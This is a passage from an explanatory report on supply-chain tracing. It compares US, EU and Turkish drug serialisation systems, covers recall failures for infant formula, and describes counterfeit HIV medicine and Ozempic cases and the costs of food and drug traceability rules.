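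The FDA reports that federal, state and local officials checked shops more than 4,000 times in the weeks after the recall. They found recalled formula at more than 175 locations across 36 states, in one case more than three weeks after the recall. That is about four locations for every 100 checks, so officials probably found no recalled formula in most checks. State and local authorities made more than 3,500 of the checks, according to Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025).

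The agency sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) to Walmart states that the company received written notice on 8 and 11 November. Officials nevertheless found the formula on Walmart shelves in 21 states between 12 and 26 November. Store staff gave several explanations. Some did not know about the recall, and others were confused about which lots it covered. Some shops had removed only part of their stock, and some had put out formula that arrived after the notice.

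Faster tracing would have done little to prevent most of these failures. The maker's name was on every can, and from 11 November the recall covered everything, so nobody needed a lot code to decide what to remove. Infant formula isn't on the FDA's list either, but adding it would not have made a shop assistant aware of the notice. Better shipment records might have helped with the late deliveries by letting a warehouse stop cans that were already on their way.

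Blocking a product at the till is another safeguard, but it can also fail. Fortune (2025), citing the FDA's letter, reports that a Target store in New Hampshire sold some of the formula on 16 November despite the company's electronic block. Officials could use shipment records to see which shops had received the formula, but they had to visit the shops to find out whether anyone had taken it off the shelves.

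## How do drug systems follow each package?

Congress has barred the FDA from making firms track individual cases of food, but it requires a unique number on almost every package of prescription medicine. The EU and Turkey have similar requirements, but the three systems use the number differently. US firms send it to the next buyer with the details of the sale. In the EU, a pharmacist checks it against a database before handing over the medicine. In Turkey, every firm reports to a government database when it sells or receives the package.

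### The code on the box

According to the FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024), a guide for drug firms, the identifier on a US bottle of tablets contains a product code, a serial number, the lot number and the expiry date. The product code and serial number together identify one bottle.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2022) uses the same four parts and lets countries add a national number, such as one for reimbursement. Manufacturers must generate the serial numbers at random, so that a guess has less than one chance in 10,000 of being right.

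This makes it hard for counterfeiters to invent a valid number, but they can still copy one from a genuine box. WHO lists other safeguards, including documents that prove the chain of ownership, checks against a database and cryptographic codes. It also points out that scanning a box can't test the medicine inside, so a valid number gives little assurance unless the packaging would show tampering.

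### One scan for a whole pallet

Scanning every bottle at every hop would take a long time, so manufacturers record which bottles they put in each case and which cases they put on each pallet. This is called aggregation. A wholesaler can then scan the pallet's code and look up which bottles should be on it without opening anything, which is called inference. For a pallet of 40 cases with 48 bottles each, one scan replaces 1,920.

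Inference is only as reliable as the packing record and the seal. The FDA advises firms to use it only while the manufacturer's or repackager's original seal is intact. If a case arrives with a broken seal, the buyer should treat the contents as suspect, unless an official opened it and left documents showing this. A wholesaler that opens a case to fill smaller orders also has to record which bottles went to which customer.

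If a packing line records a bottle in the wrong case, every firm that handles the sealed case will copy the mistake, and their records will all agree. The buyer's record is a useful check on the seller's in ordinary adjacent-hop tracing, but when firms infer a sealed case's contents, both records may depend on a single scan at the factory.

The error may go unnoticed until someone opens the case and finds, as in one of the FDA's examples, nine bottles instead of ten. The FDA expects the buyer and seller to resolve such a discrepancy within ten business days. The buyer should not resell the affected medicine until they do.

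Argentina, Pakistan, Russia and Saudi Arabia require aggregation, according to WHO. The US and EU rules don't explicitly require it, but firms would struggle to comply efficiently without it. WHO warns that requiring serial numbers without aggregation could slow the supply chain with manual scanning.

Repackaging breaks the link between a package and its original number. A US repackager must put a new identifier on each package and keep records linking the new identifier to the manufacturer's for at least six years. The EU system links the old and new numbers by batch, so it may not show which original box became which new one.

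### A history that travelled with the drug

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law in November 2013. From January 2015, or July for pharmacies, a buyer could not accept a prescription drug unless the seller provided three kinds of information:

- The transaction information described the sale, including the drug, its strength, the number of containers, the lot number, the date, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller.
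- The transaction statement was the seller's assurance that it was an authorised firm and had not knowingly shipped a suspect product or altered the history.
- The transaction history covered the earlier sales.

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360eee–1* and the definitions before it set out these duties. They define the history, which travelled with the package from one owner to the next, as including "the transaction information for each prior transaction going back to the manufacturer".

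In practice, the history often stopped one hop short of the manufacturer. Suppose a manufacturer sells a bottle to Wholesaler 1, which sells it to Wholesaler 2, which sells it to a pharmacy. Because Wholesaler 1 bought directly from the manufacturer, it could give Wholesaler 2 a statement saying so and leave out the lot number and the date of the first sale. Wholesaler 2's history then began with Wholesaler 1 and included a note that Wholesaler 1 had declared a direct purchase. The pharmacist could see both wholesalers' names but had to rely on that declaration for the first hop.

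Returned medicine was another exception. If a pharmacy sent back unsold bottles, the wholesaler could resell them with a document that began the history with the wholesaler and omitted any earlier owners.

The history also didn't have to include serial numbers. It gave the quantity of a drug, and sometimes its lot, but couldn't prove that a particular bottle had been in the shipment. A dishonest seller could attach a genuine history to the wrong bottles, and some sellers forged the history.

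### Why US law ended the history

Under the same Act, the duty to provide and receive the history ended on 27 November 2023, and a duty to trace individual packages electronically began. Sellers must now send the identifier of every package they sell, with the details of their own sale but not of earlier ones. The pharmacist in the example learns that Wholesaler 2 sold the bottle but no longer receives the name of Wholesaler 1.

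To replace the history, the U.S. Code requires systems that can "promptly facilitate gathering the information necessary" to show each transaction going back to the manufacturer. Federal and state officials can request this information during a recall or while investigating a suspect or illegitimate product. An authorised firm in the supply chain can also request it, but only to investigate a suspect product or to help officials with their request.

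The FDA recommends that firms keep control of their own data, either in separate databases or in a few shared ones. When a request arrives, each firm that bought or sold the package supplies its part of the record. This on-request assembly is also the basic design of the US food rule.

The law also shortened some response times:

| Firm | Time to answer officials before 27 November 2023 | Time since then |
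|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, wholesaler or repackager | One business day, and no more than 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Pharmacy | Two business days | Two business days |

Officials can allow a different reasonable time if the circumstances call for it. The deadlines apply to each firm, so the waits can add up as they do in a food traceback. If an investigator starts at the pharmacy and every firm uses the maximum time, identifying Wholesaler 2 takes two working days, Wholesaler 1 a third and the manufacturer a fourth.

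But a drug package identifies its manufacturer, whereas a lettuce investigator may not know which farm to call. A drug investigator can therefore ask the manufacturer and the pharmacy at the same time. After one day, the manufacturer names Wholesaler 1. By the second day, both Wholesaler 1 and the pharmacy have named Wholesaler 2, so the two traces meet in half the time a single trace would take. If they lead to different places, someone may have copied the package's number onto a second bottle.

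Before 2023, this shortcut was less useful because the records might identify only the lot. A manufacturer could have sold the same lot to dozens of wholesalers, and the investigator would have had to follow all of them. With serial numbers, an investigator can follow one bottle from either end, and sellers don't have to send its whole history to every buyer.

This helps explain why even the Partnership for Safe Medicines (2023), which campaigns against counterfeit medicines, accepted the end of the history. In a letter to the FDA, the group called the change "a fair tradeoff" and argued that a complete history would be less critical once fully electronic records made investigations easier.

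Commercial secrecy was probably another consideration, since a history that travels with the package reveals a seller's suppliers. The Act repeatedly requires the new system to protect confidential commercial information, and the FDA based its advice about separate databases partly on what the industry preferred. The amount of data may also have mattered. Two bottles in the same delivery may have had different previous owners, so a seller would have had to track several histories and match each to the right serial numbers.

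The Partnership nevertheless asked the FDA to keep the history until the whole supply chain had switched to electronic records. Many manufacturers of patented drugs sell only to a few distributors, so a pharmacist who sees an unfamiliar firm at the start of a history has reason to suspect fraud. The Partnership cited a Texas pharmacist who used a history to uncover counterfeit HIV medicine in 2021 while looking into a price discrepancy.

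That example shows a weakness of assembling the history only on request. A pharmacist could read the history that travelled with a package out of curiosity, or because a price seemed odd. Under the new system, a firm can request the earlier transactions only when it is investigating a suspect product. An unusual price might justify a request, but the pharmacist has to notice it first, without the clue of an unfamiliar distributor's name.

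The FDA delayed enforcing the electronic requirements for a year because of concerns about whether firms were ready, according to Mondaq's *Trading partners may exhale*. The Act also lets the agency give small pharmacies more time. But the FDA confirmed in January 2024 that the duty to provide the history had ended on the original date. This created the gap that the Partnership had warned about. For at least a year, pharmacists had no legal right to receive the history, and the agency was not yet enforcing the system meant to replace it.

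### Checking the box at the counter in Europe

The EU check, which most member states have applied since February 2019, was designed to keep fake medicine from patients rather than to record each box's path. Before a manufacturer releases a box, the company licensed to market the medicine ensures that the box's identifier is in a database for each country where it will be sold. A central hub connects the national databases.

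When a pharmacist scans the box, the system looks for an active identifier with the same product code and serial number. If it finds one, the pharmacist supplies the medicine and marks the number as used, which the regulation calls decommissioning. If the number is unknown or already used, the system raises an alert and the pharmacist must not supply a box that may be fake. The database must answer at least 95 percent of these queries in under 300 milliseconds, not counting internet delays.

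Suppose a counterfeiter copies the number of a genuine box onto a fake one. Whichever box reaches a pharmacist first will pass, and the second will trigger the alert. If the fake arrives first, a patient may already have taken its contents by the time the genuine box fails. The alert shows that two boxes share a number, but the database can't identify the fake or show where it entered the supply chain.

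The EU therefore also requires wholesalers to verify boxes returned by pharmacies or other wholesalers, and boxes bought from a wholesaler outside the manufacturer's or licence holder's own distribution arrangements. The European Commission (2016) explains in the preamble to the original regulation that past cases had shown that these boxes were more likely to be falsified. It chose checks at the two ends of the supply chain, with extra checks for higher-risk boxes, after comparing the costs and benefits of several options.

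Each check leaves an entry in an audit trail, with the user's identity and what the user did, so the trail can contain part of a box's path. A box that passes through two outside wholesalers may have entries from both, while one that travels through the manufacturer's usual distributor may have none between the factory and the pharmacy. Investigators have to find the missing hops in the firms' own sales records.

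Few people can read this partial trail. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies can see only the entries they created, plus basic product information and the status of the number. The organisation that runs the database needs the firms' written agreement to look at the trail, unless it is investigating a possible fake. National authorities can obtain the trail immediately on request.

The EU system is better suited to stopping a recalled medicine. The licence holder must have the numbers of the recalled boxes deactivated in every country where the recall applies. Any pharmacist who later scans one of those boxes gets a warning, even if nobody knows where the box has been or the pharmacist has missed the recall notice. But the system can't stop boxes that patients have already taken home, and it works only if pharmacists scan every box.

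### Reporting every sale to the government in Turkey

Turkey's Drug Tracking System (İTS) covers the hops that the EU system usually leaves out. According to the Law Library of Congress, a firm reports each sale of a package to a central database, and the buyer separately confirms receipt. The database compares the two reports and rejects a transaction that doesn't fit the package's earlier record.

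When a box goes from a manufacturer through one wholesaler to a pharmacy and then to a patient, the firms send six reports: its manufacture, the manufacturer's sale, the wholesaler's receipt and sale, and the pharmacy's receipt and sale. If an insurer pays for the medicine, it sends a seventh. Turkey's drug market amounted to 2.3 billion packages in 2018. If all of them had followed this route, the database would have received almost 14 billion reports that year, not counting those from insurers.

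Aggregation makes it easier to follow each package. GS1 (2013) describes how Turkish suppliers upload a list of a shipment's contents while it is in transit. The receiving firm can then match the delivery to the list.

İTS compares the buyer's and seller's records immediately, whereas food investigators compare them after an outbreak. A missing or contradictory report can therefore be found before the medicine reaches a patient, and the authorities can look up the medicine's path without asking each firm for its records.

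Turkey built this complete record in phases. According to İEİS, the Turkish drug manufacturers' association, the first phase in 2010 covered only drug companies and pharmacies, roughly the two ends of the chain. The second phase, which began in 2012 according to a timeline from the Turkish Medicines and Medical Devices Agency, added wholesalers and required identification on transport packages. A country can therefore start with the two ends and add the hops between them later, once firms are used to the numbers.

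The agency also uses the database to see how much of each medicine is in stock around the country, so it can direct supplies to regions running short. Neither the US nor the EU design gives a regulator this kind of live overview. But the database also gives the Turkish government detailed knowledge of every firm's trade and makes the whole market depend on one system.

Russia and South Korea have also chosen central systems, and WHO groups both with Turkey among the countries that follow medicines at each change of ownership. Before a package is first sold in Russia, its manufacturer also pays the government for a cryptographic code based on the package's identifier. The fees help fund the database. A counterfeiter who invents a serial number can't easily produce the matching code, but one who copies the entire label copies the code too, so Russia still needs the database to detect when the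 same identifier appears in two places.

A central database can compare reports but can't check the packages themselves. If a seller and a buyer both report a sale that never took place, their reports will match. In *Country experiences on implementation of traceability for medical products*, WHO (2025) cautions that tracing may not keep all falsified medicines out of the supply chain, although it can reduce the risk and help detect them earlier.

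### What "full track and trace" includes

WHO classifies drug systems by where the data are kept (in one database, in a few, or with each firm) and by how often firms have to document or verify a package. In "full track and trace", this happens at every change of ownership. In "point of dispense verification", it happens when a patient is about to receive the medicine, with optional checks earlier. WHO lists the United States, Turkey, Russia, South Korea and Argentina under full track and trace, and the EU under point of dispense verification.

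When WHO published this classification in 2021, US sellers were still passing on the history. They no longer do, but the US system still fits the definition because every sale comes with a document. The label therefore covers two very different arrangements:

| System | What firms share routinely | Who can read the whole path without asking each firm? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 to 2023 | A history of earlier sales, with exceptions | The latest buyer, usually back to the first wholesaler |
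| United States, under the rules since November 2023 | Package numbers and details of the seller's own sale | Nobody |
| EU | The package number and the results of checks | Nobody, because the database leaves out many hops |
| Turkey | Every sale and receipt | The government |

"Full" refers to how many handovers leave a record, not how much of the path anyone can see. One-up, one-down records would therefore also count as full if every firm kept them.

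The label is also a poor guide to how often anyone checks a package against the manufacturer's numbers. An EU pharmacist normally has to make this check for every box. A US pharmacist compares a delivery with the list the seller sent, and has to check serial numbers against the manufacturer's only when a product is suspect. Even then, the law requires checking only three packages or 10 percent of the suspect product, whichever is greater.

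## What have full-chain drug records caught and missed?

Between 2015 and 2023, US sellers had to pass on records of a drug's earlier sales. Investigators could usually find out who had owned a medicine, and a Texas pharmacist used one drug's history to expose a fake. In the same period, a Maryland wholesaler sold more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV medicine with false paperwork. The extra claims in a full history help buyers only if someone checks them.

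### Forty-four medicines traced to their makers

*Ownership—But Not Physical Movement—of Selected Drugs Can Be Traced* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) describes an attempt to trace 44 medicines from the pharmacy back to the manufacturer. The investigators deliberately chose difficult cases. They picked medicines that criminals often steal, divert or counterfeit, such as the HIV drug Truvada. They also picked independent pharmacies that had dispensed dangerous drug combinations, which they took as a sign that the pharmacies might be careless or dishonest in other ways.

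The investigators asked each pharmacy for its purchase records, which named the wholesaler. They asked the wholesaler for the documents it had sent to the pharmacy and those it had received when it bought the drug. They then asked the manufacturer for its documents. A trace succeeded only if, at every sale, the documents included the drug's name, product code, lot number and number of containers, and both firms' names and addresses, and these details matched.

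By this standard, the investigators traced the ownership of 37 of the 44 medicines. In four of the seven failures, a manufacturer had left out the wholesalers' street addresses. In two others, the manufacturer reported selling more containers than the wholesaler reported buying. One firm had probably counted containers and the other the cases that held them, since the figures for one shipment were 64 and 32. In the last case, a wholesaler refused to supply any records because it found complying with the law too time-consuming.

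Only the refusal stopped the investigators. In the other six cases they knew both firms but could not match every detail, and an appendix to the report counts 43 of the 44 medicines as traced. Either result is much better than the five complete traces out of 40 in the 2009 food test. The drug firms had kept lot numbers, which most food shops and distributors had not, and the chains were short, with only five of the 44 medicines having passed through more than one wholesaler.

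This is also a weak test of the travelling history because the chains are short. With one wholesaler between manufacturer and pharmacy, a history adds very little to the two firms' ordinary sales records. The investigators also went from firm to firm and compared both sides of each sale, as they would have with adjacent records.

The sample was not random, so the results can't be used to estimate how many US medicines are traceable. The investigators approached 55 pharmacies, but nine never supplied records and so aren't among the 44. Counting those nine as failures would lower the success rate from 84 percent to 70 percent. Nobody visited the firms to compare the documents with the goods, so two firms that had invented the same sale would have passed.

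Two earlier surveys had found gaps in the paperwork. The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 40 pharmacies between December 2016 and February 2017 for *Drug Supply Chain Security*. Fourteen had received incomplete information from their suppliers, and two did not know that the tracing law existed. In a separate survey of 31 wholesalers, the office found that 14 left out some required details. The three largest wholesalers, which earned more than 80 percent of the industry's revenue, left out nothing, so the gaps probably affected a much smaller share of medicines than of firms.

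Investigators can still identify every owner despite most of these gaps. In the 2020 test, 23 of the 37 successful traces also had missing or mismatched details that the investigators had not needed, such as a tablet's strength or a sale date that was wrong by one day. But the FDA tells firms to treat missing information as a possible sign of a fake. If most genuine documents contain some error, pharmacists will learn to ignore errors.

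### Firms that hold a drug without owning it

For 21 of the 44 medicines, the records did not show everywhere the drug had been. The law requires a record when a drug changes owner, but the owner may hire a logistics firm to store and ship it. The firm never buys the drug, so its name doesn't have to appear in the records.

Logistics firms had handled 15 of the medicines, and the records omitted them in seven cases. More often, an owner had given the address of its head office or billing department instead of its warehouse. This affected 19 medicines, five of which also had a logistics firm missing from their records. One wholesaler's documents accounted for 13 of the 19.

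Three of the 19 were supplies of Lantus, an insulin that has to be kept cold. If a warehouse let it get too warm, investigators might not be able to identify the warehouse from the sales records, even though those would name every owner. FDA staff told the inspector general that they need to know a drug's location to work out where a fake entered the supply chain or where somebody diverted a genuine product. They can get this from invoices and packing slips, but have to request those from each firm.

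The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to require a record of a drug's physical path. The FDA agreed that the information was important. The office closed the recommendation in March 2023, marking it resolved by an "acceptable alternative" rather than implemented.

### A cheap bottle in Texas

Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Pharmacists and the DSCSA are already protecting patients* (2022) describes how a Texas pharmacist uncovered counterfeit HIV medicine in July 2021. To save money, he had ordered Gilead's Biktarvy from an unfamiliar wholesaler that offered it to him for less than his main wholesaler charged. It arrived with a history of its earlier sales.

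The history listed AmerisourceBergen, his main wholesaler, which appeared to have sold the medicine to somebody else for less than it was charging him. He sent the bill and the history to AmerisourceBergen, Gilead and the new seller.

AmerisourceBergen soon replied that the history was false. It had checked its transaction data and found that the medicine had never passed through its facilities, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. The pharmacist set the bottles aside before any patient received them, and the seller refunded him.

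BioSpace identifies the seller as Scripts Wholesale. In June 2023, federal prosecutors charged its owner with conspiring to sell diverted HIV medicine with false documents, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Steven Diamantstein*. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2022, since updated) lists the case as still in progress.

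In its 2023 letter to the FDA, the Partnership for Safe Medicines argued that the complete history let the pharmacist choose the firm most likely to answer quickly. He could also have asked the seller, but a dishonest seller would have confirmed its own story.

If the document had covered only the last sale, it would have shown that Scripts sold the bottles to the pharmacy, which was true. A forged full history has to connect the drug to its manufacturer, so unless a genuine distributor is part of the fraud, it must include at least one sale that an honest firm can deny. This gives full histories an advantage over adjacent records, but only if the buyer contacts that firm.

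### How Safe Chain's histories deceived buyers

Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler, sold to thousands of pharmacies. According to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd used the company to buy and resell more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV medicine between April 2020 and September 2021. They paid their suppliers more than $92.8 million and made a profit on the resales.

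One supplier testified that he had bought medicine from patients on the street, removed their labels and shipped the bottles in cardboard boxes, some found in the rubbish. Some bottles contained the wrong drug. A patient testified that he lost consciousness for 24 hours after taking an antipsychotic from a bottle labelled as HIV medicine.

The Boyds' paperwork made the bottles look as if they came from legitimate distributors, according to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. A jury convicted both brothers in October 2025. In March 2026, Charles was sentenced to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18.

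Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021), from its civil suit against Safe Chain and dozens of others, describes how the false histories worked. These are Gilead's allegations, not the jury's findings. Safe Chain's lawyer denied them, and the company settled with Gilead for $2.7 million in 2024.

Gilead sold its HIV medicines to only 16 US distributors, which it listed on its website. Many of Safe Chain's histories named some other firm as the first buyer, so a pharmacist could have spotted the lie by checking the list. Other histories began with a listed distributor. To disprove those, Gilead had to search its own sales records for the lot and ask the distributor whether it had sold anything to the next firm.

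Safe Chain also produced two histories for the same sale. The version it gave a pharmacy in January 2021 showed Gilead selling directly to a firm called Gentek, which was not an authorised distributor. The version it gave Gilead in February added a sale to an authorised distributor in Puerto Rico, along with a date and reference number missing from the first. Data in the files showed that Safe Chain had created the second version six weeks after the first.

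The second history was longer and more convincing, but just as false. Gilead could show that Safe Chain had changed the history because the pharmacy still had the original. One benefit of sending the history with the product is that a seller can't rewrite the copies it has already sent out.

A buyer who checked a supplier's licence could also be misled. Gilead alleges that Safe Chain and its marketing partner paid a licensed Texas wholesaler up to $1,500 an order to pose as the buyer of medicine from an unlicensed supplier. The medicine then appeared to reach Safe Chain from a legitimate firm. Safe Chain's purchase orders listed the payment as a "pass through fee".

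When Safe Chain asked another supplier to prove that it had bought medicine from Cesar Castillo, an authorised distributor, the confirmation email came from an address that imitated the distributor's, on a web domain registered about a week earlier. Cesar Castillo told Gilead that it had never heard of either company. Anyone checking a drug's history therefore needs to find the other firm's contact details independently of the seller.

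Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026) describes trial exhibits showing that Safe Chain sold some bottles of medicine without histories and hired a consultant to supply the documents later. The law prohibited pharmacies from accepting medicine without the paperwork, but some evidently did.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Gilead learned of the scheme from patients and pharmacies who found the wrong tablets in bottles. The first report about a bottle from Safe Chain came in August 2020. Gilead says it asked for that bottle's history at least five times before Safe Chain supplied it in late February 2021. While Gilead was waiting, Safe Chain bought more than 8,000 further bottles from Gentek, the supplier named in the history.

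Gilead obtained a court order and seized Safe Chain's stock in July 2021, 11 months after the first report. Federal prosecutors did not indict the owners until June 2024. The Partnership for Safe Medicines argues that the FDA should have stepped in sooner.

People inside Safe Chain had noticed problems too. According to Gilead's complaint, a compliance specialist checked one of the histories as the Texas pharmacist had, by asking a distributor about it, and learned that the sale it recorded had never happened. Her superiors told the owners, and the company kept buying from the same supplier. At the trial, the former director of compliance testified that she had repeatedly warned the Boyds about their suppliers.

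The price was another warning. Gilead says it charges all its authorised distributors the same list price, so a bottle should not get cheaper after several firms have each taken a profit. Safe Chain advertised prices below the list price. A pharmacy could see that this was suspicious without any record of the earlier sales, but acting on the suspicion would mean giving up a bargain.

Safe Chain was part of a larger trade. *Gilead says $250M in counterfeit HIV drugs ended up with patients* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Gilead counted 85,247 counterfeit bottles over two years. Gilead uses "counterfeit" for both fake pills and genuine medicine with false documents or altered packaging, so the total doesn't show how many patients received the wrong drug.

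The trade may have continued under the newer electronic rules. In April 2026, Gilead sued 10 pharmacies and 15 people for allegedly selling diverted HIV medicine on websites where pharmacies trade with each other. According to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Pain Relief Rx, et al* (2026), most of the evidence came from a cooperating pharmacist who bought suspect medicine from four of these sites between December 2025 and March 2026.

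### Genuine numbers on fake medicine

Gilead's web page *Authorized Distributors* warns pharmacies not to rely on a successful serial-number check alone. In the Safe Chain case, Gilead found that counterfeiters had emptied its genuine bottles, put other tablets inside and resealed them. A reused bottle can still have its original, valid number.

Counterfeiters can also copy a number onto new packaging. In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic* warned of fake pens of the diabetes drug at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs.

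Two months later, the FDA announced that it had seized thousands of fake Ozempic pens in the legitimate US supply chain. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Why Counterfeit Ozempic Is A Global-Growth Industry* that a firm was helping a doctor vet pens he hoped to buy from a New York warehouse. When he sent photographs, the firm's quality director, Angela Powell, noticed that every box had the same serial number. The firm called the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, and the FDA issued its warning three days later.

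The lot number on those boxes was genuine and belonged to more than 100,000 real units, so checking it would not have revealed the fraud. Powell discovered the fraud by comparing several boxes and seeing that the serial number was repeated. If the counterfeiters had copied a different genuine serial number onto each box, she would have needed another clue.

The sales history did not expose the fake pens either. It gave the warehouse's address but not the name of the firm that ran it, and one document listed 10,000 units in the delivery while another listed 20,000. Powell twice sent questions to the company listed as the buyer and received no answer. Some of the pens had already been sold by the time the FDA issued its warning.

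Further fakes reached the US supply chain in 2025. Several hundred pens that the FDA seized in April had a genuine lot number but false serial numbers, according to HealthDay's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (2025). In December, FDA (2025) reported seizing dozens more with another genuine lot number. This time the agency told pharmacists and patients to check the label, because on the fakes "EXP/LOT" was to the left of the date and lot number instead of above them. The alert gave no serial numbers, so it doesn't show whether the counterfeiters had copied genuine ones.

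### Contamination before the first sale

A drug's recorded history can be accurate and still leave out early steps in its production. The US tracing law covers finished drugs, and the history goes back only to the manufacturer, so it omits the firms that supplied the ingredients. The law also generally defines the manufacturer as the company that holds the FDA's approval for the drug, which may have paid another company to make it.

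In early 2008, US patients had severe and sometimes fatal reactions to the blood thinner heparin made by a well-known manufacturer. In March, the FDA identified a contaminant called oversulfated chondroitin sulfate in the active ingredient, which came from China. The contaminant resembled heparin so closely that the standard tests of the time did not detect it.

The tracing law did not yet exist, but its histories would have led from a hospital back to the manufacturer and no further. They could have helped officials find other vials from the same lots. To find the source, investigators had to learn which batches of the ingredient had gone into those vials and who had supplied those batches. The ingredient came from pig intestines, which workshops processed and other firms combined before the material reached the factory, and all of those hops came before a US drug history begins.

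## What does each design cost, and who pays?

The FDA estimates that moving higher-risk US foods from adjacent records to on-request assembly would cost American firms about $570 million a year. Tracing prescription drugs probably costs a similar amount, spread over far fewer businesses. Both changes have stalled, partly because small firms struggled to comply and partly because firms need data that their suppliers may not send. The firms that pay for better records are often not the ones that gain from them.

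### The official estimates

The food figures come from the FDA's impact analysis, *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022). They cover the costs the rule adds to those of the existing one-up, one-down duty, including equipment, training and time spent reading the rule. The drug figures come from the FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Requirements* (2025), a statement justifying the paperwork the law requires.

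| Item | Yearly estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food rule: cost to US firms | $570 million | $63 million to $2.3 billion | About 324,000 firms; published research and a panel of industry experts |
| Food rule: fewer illnesses | $780 million | $59 million to $2.2 billion | Past outbreaks, assuming tracebacks take 83 percent less time |
| Food rule: narrower recalls | $575 million | $233 million to $1.8 billion | Experts' judgements of past outbreaks |
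| Drug law: running the systems | $328.5 million | None given | 70,000 businesses; an average cost for each type |
| Drug law: staff time | $306 million | None given | 2.55 million hours at $120 an hour |

We can't tell from these figures which design is cheaper. The food estimates convert 20 years of costs and benefits, including the initial investment, into equal yearly amounts in 2020 dollars. The drug estimates cover one year of operation, so they leave out what firms spent setting up their systems. But they include the cost of numbering every package and investigating fakes, which the food rule doesn't require. The drug statement also gives no value for the benefits.

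The FDA puts the total for drug firms' staff time at $292 million. That total includes 7,050 hours for reports to the agency, but the statement's table of those reports lists 121,400. Correcting this gives the $306 million above. Almost three quarters of the hours are spent telling trading partners about fakes and other illegitimate products. Recording sales takes less than 5 percent of the hours, because the FDA assumes 70 billion records a year at about 0.006 seconds each. If each record took someone a full second, recording sales would cost $2.3 billion. The estimate therefore depends on almost complete automation, which small pharmacies are probably the least likely to have.

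In the EU, the 2011 directive behind the medicines system makes manufacturers pay for the databases. Manufacturers also have to equip their packing lines, and pharmacies and wholesalers need their own scanners and software, so the databases would be only part of the total cost. The money spent on them would buy checks at the two ends of the supply chain rather than a record of every sale.

The highest cost estimate for the food rule alone is about 37 times the lowest. The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls the estimates rough because the FDA had no data collected for this purpose.

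The health benefits depend heavily on the assumption that tracebacks will take 83 percent less time. Skipping the distributor would have shortened the 2012 tomato trace by only about a third, so the remaining firms would also have had to reply much faster to reach 83 percent. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that foodborne illness costs the United States $75 billion a year, about 100 times the benefit that the FDA expects from fewer illnesses.

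Adding the two benefits together may also overstate the total. The FDA points out that a particular contamination might lead to a very broad recall or to avoidable illnesses, but not both.

The agency also considers an economic argument against its estimate for recalls. If firms already bear the full cost of overly broad recalls, they should have bought better tracing wherever it cost less than the recalls it would prevent. They haven't, so the rule probably costs them more than it saves them in recalls. But one firm's good records may not protect it when officials warn against all leafy greens and its competitors can't show where theirs came from. Each firm can therefore have good reason not to pay for tracing alone, even if all would gain from paying together.

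### The price of one broad warning

On 20 November 2018, US and Canadian officials told people not to eat any romaine lettuce because of an *E. coli* outbreak. They narrowed the warning in stages, and by 13 December it covered only three Californian counties. That day investigators found the outbreak strain in a reservoir on a farm in Santa Barbara County, which has less than 8 percent of California's lettuce acreage.

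Spalding, Goodhue and colleagues (2023), in *Economic damages of food-safety incidents in complex markets*, estimate that the warning and its aftermath cost society between $275 million and $343 million. They estimated what prices and sales would have been without the warning and compared these with the actual figures for the eight weeks it lasted and the 12 weeks after. The total includes losses to consumers, workers and other suppliers as well as to the lettuce trade, but not the harm to the 62 people who fell ill.

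Narrower recalls alone would cover the food rule's cost only if they prevented the entire loss from about two such warnings a year. Officials traced nine outbreaks to Californian produce between 2016 and September 2021, and only two led to public warnings. The rule also covers other foods and growing regions, so it could still save $575 million a year, but savings on Californian lettuce would probably be only a small part of that.

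Most of the romaine losses came in the first few weeks, when shops and restaurants removed lettuce regardless of where it was grown. Spalding and colleagues argue that limiting the warning to Santa Barbara County from the start would have avoided much of the damage. But investigators would have needed to have found the county already, or to delay the warning while they traced the lettuce.

Precise tracing doesn't guarantee that customers will keep buying the safe product. Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze (2022), in *Tracing Produce from Farm to Retail and Food Safety in the U.S.*, cite a study of three Californian egg recalls in 2010, which found that egg sales fell even though shoppers could tell the recalled eggs from the safe ones.

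Their own model includes this fall in demand and puts the benefit of tracing lettuce at $48 million to $139 million a year. It may overstate the benefit because it assumes that farmers can't change their planting or harvesting after an outbreak. They also cite an earlier estimate for California's leafy-green industry, which puts the costs at $3 million to $110 million, depending on the technology, and the benefits at $10 million to $95 million. These ranges overlap so much that tracing could easily cost the industry more than it is worth, or much less.

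### Small firms and other firms' data

Restaurants and shops make up 89 percent of the firms the food rule covers, according to the Government Accountability Office's figures, and about 98 percent of all covered firms count as small businesses. The FDA's estimate averages about $1,200 a year for each farm, shop, restaurant or other site, but costs vary widely. One business told the agency that switching from paper to electronic records cost $10,000 at first and $2,500 a year afterwards. The FDA accepts that some small firms' costs will exceed 1 percent of their revenue.

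After these complaints, the FDA dropped some of the facts it had proposed that firms record, such as the time of delivery and the name of the transporter. It also excused farms with sales below $250,000 a year, and other firms below $1 million, from producing the sortable spreadsheet. Both changes reduce the burden on firms, but the second makes more work for investigators when a small firm's records matter. Firms may also pass costs on to shoppers, though the FDA found no evidence from which to estimate how much.

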